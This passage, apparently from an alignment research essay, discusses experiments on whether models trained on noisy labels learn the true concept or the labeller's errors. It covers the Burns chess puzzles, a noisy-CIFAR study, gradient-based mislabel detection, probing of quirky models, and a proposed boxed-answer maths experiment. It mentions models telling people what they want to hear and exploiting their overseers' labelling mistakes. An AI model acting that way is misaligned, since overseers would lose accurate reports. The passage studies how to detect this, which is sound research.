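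A failure could have causes other than the model deliberately telling people what they wanted to hear. Christiano expected that problem to become severe eventually, but he expected models like GPT-3 to fail to generalize in more ordinary ways. Success would also be limited evidence, because text from the internet contains many honest explanations of French and few convincing bluffs about it. He thought a game such as StarCraft might be a better test if the model had read nothing about it.

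In a related experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles and tested them on harder ones. The models often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training. On the hardest puzzles, they did about as well as models with no puzzle training, or slightly worse. But these models may have been unable to solve the hardest puzzles at all. Christiano's design avoids this ambiguity by choosing subjects where the model already uses what it knows.

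### Looking inside the model

A model's answers may follow its noisy training labels even when its internal representation tracks the true ones. In *Noisy Labels Can Induce Good Representations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and changed 80% of the training labels to the next class on the list. A network trained on these labels with Liu and colleagues' method for limiting memorization classified only 0.2% of test images correctly, worse than guessing. They then kept the network's earlier layers and fitted a new linear layer to 1,000 clean labels, ten per class, which raised accuracy to 75.8%.

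The network had evidently learned to tell the classes apart and attached the wrong labels to them. It could not have predicted those labels without recognizing the true classes.

The same study also tested errors that do not depend on the true label. The task was to find the largest value attached to any point in a network, but the wrong labels gave the largest number of connections at any point instead. With many wrong labels, all three model designs did badly. The researchers then replaced the final layers with new ones trained on clean labels for 10% of the data. This cut the error about a thousandfold for a design that could not detect connections, and tenfold for one that learned the values more easily than the connections. It barely helped a design that learned the connections more easily. A model trained on noisy labels therefore does not always learn the concept, and whether it does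 can depend on which rule is easier for it to learn.

In a 2026 preprint on finding and fixing wrong labels, Li and colleagues used an automatic check to remove mislabelled examples. It looks for traces of wrong labels in a trained network without using any clean ones. The check relies on each example's *gradient*, which shows how each of the network's parameters would have to change to fit that example's label better. Once the network has memorized a wrong label, the gradient is small, but its pattern can still reveal the error. A cat labelled "dog" activates the parts of the network that respond to cats, while the correction to the parameters comes from the label "dog".

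The method works in three steps:

1. It removes the overall size of each gradient, leaving only how the change is spread across the parameters.
2. It compares this pattern with the average pattern for each class and finds the closest class other than the current label.
3. It relabels the example as that class and recalculates the pattern. If the new pattern fits its class better than the old one did, the method flags the label as wrong.

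This method separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 on the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10, even after the networks had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels. The ordinary loss gave an AUC of only about 0.74 to 0.76. The method worked less well on text, with an average AUC of 0.72, but still did better than the loss.

When the check used just the network's final features and outputs, its average AUC on images after long training was only 0.65. This fits the results from quirky models, whose later layers were more likely to follow the wrong answers, and from the 2020 study, where replacing the last layers recovered the concept.

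The method also missed more of the errors that people are likely to share. In one test, it found 39% of the wrong labels on images that nearly everyone classified correctly, but only 11% to 18% on images that people often got wrong. It is probably better at finding random labelling errors that a network has memorized than systematic ones it has learned.

### Why a decodable concept may go unused

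A probe can show that the activations contain enough information to identify the right answer, but the model may not use that information when it answers. In Bob's prompts, a probe fitted to the correct labels had an AUC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 in Alice's, although the models had learned to give Bob's answers. Training on clean labels may also teach the probe to combine features that the model never combines.

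Fitting the same probe to the model before training gives a baseline, as it did for Burns and colleagues. Only improvement over that baseline can have come from the noisy labels. A second probe could test whether the labeller's verdict can also be decoded. If both the concept and the verdict can be decoded, the probes alone cannot show which one determines the model's answer.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the direction a probe has found by changing the activations along that direction and checking whether the model's answer changes. Mallen and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the type of probe. Directions calculated from the difference between the average activations for true and false examples affected the models' output far more than directions from two other standard methods. A direction can therefore predict the truth well and still have little influence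 on what the model says.

Even a large effect doesn't settle the question, because its direction matters too. Suppose a model has learned to reverse the truth on long questions. If a researcher shifts its activations from "false" towards "true" on a long question, its answer should move from "true" to "false", because the model uses the concept only to work out what the labeller would say. If the model reports the truth instead, its answer should move the other way. The researcher should therefore make the change on examples with planted errors and predict the result beforehand.

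### One full design

The company could combine these ideas in an experiment on school mathematics, where a computer program can check the answers:

1. Collect 20,000 answers, half right and half wrong. Draw a box around the final result in a random 20% of them.
2. Give every answer its correct label, except that wrong answers with a box get the label "correct". This makes 10% of the labels wrong.
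3. Train copies of one starting model on these noisy labels. Train others on the correct labels, as clean-trained controls, and others on random labels. Use the same answers and boxes for all of them, and fix the length of training in advance.
4. Test every model on 1,000 new right answers and 1,000 new wrong ones, showing each answer once with a box and once without.

Because the boxes are assigned at random, boxed answers are no harder than the others. Each answer is also shown twice, so only the box can explain a consistent difference between the verdicts. The table gives the share of answers that each model should call "correct", assuming the clean-trained control is 95% accurate.

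| Model | Right answers without a box | Wrong answers without a box | Wrong answers with a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels, if it learned the concept | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Noisy labels, if it learned the labelling process | 95% | 5% | 100% |
| Clean-trained control | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Random labels, if training has to supply the concept | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Random labels, if the model already applies the concept | 85% | 15% | 15% |

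The main result is how much more often a model passes wrong answers with a box than without one. The difference should be about zero for a model that learned the concept and 95 points for one that learned the labelling process. If the clean-trained control passes 8% of wrong answers with a box and 5% without, boxes slightly raise the pass rate for some reason other than the noisy labels, and the company should subtract those 3 points from the noisy-trained model's difference. A model that is less accurate in general would pass more wrong answers of both kinds, so it would not be mistaken for one that learned the labelling process.

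The random-label control helps explain a success. If the control model already rejects 85% of wrong answers, then another model's ignoring the boxes shows that the concept it had before training can withstand 2,000 wrong labels, but not that it learned the concept from the other labels.

The result could well fall between the two extremes, with the model passing, say, 40% of wrong answers with a box. The company could then repeat the experiment, labelling 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxed wrong answers "correct" instead of all of them. A model that has learned the labelling process should reject clearly wrong answers at 20% and 40% but start passing them once the share exceeds half, while a model that keeps to the concept should reject them throughout. The company could also measure the effect of the box at several points in training to see whether the model rejects these answers at first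 and learns to pass them later.

If the model does copy the error, the company could fit a probe to its activations on answers without boxes and apply it to wrong answers with boxes. If the probe still identifies those answers as wrong, the model's activations contain information about correctness, as they did in the quirky models. The model can use the box to predict when a label will be wrong, much as the quirky models used Bob's name.

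Real reviewers' habits are rarely so easy to separate from the mathematics, so the company should also plant a labelling error that depends on the mathematics itself. For example, it could label an answer "correct" whenever its only mistake is a lost minus sign. If the untrained model, given a good prompt, rejects these answers but the trained model passes them, the trained model has learned the labeller's exception. If the untrained model passes them too, the trained model may never have been able to recognise the mistake, since none of the noisy labels marked such an answer wrong.
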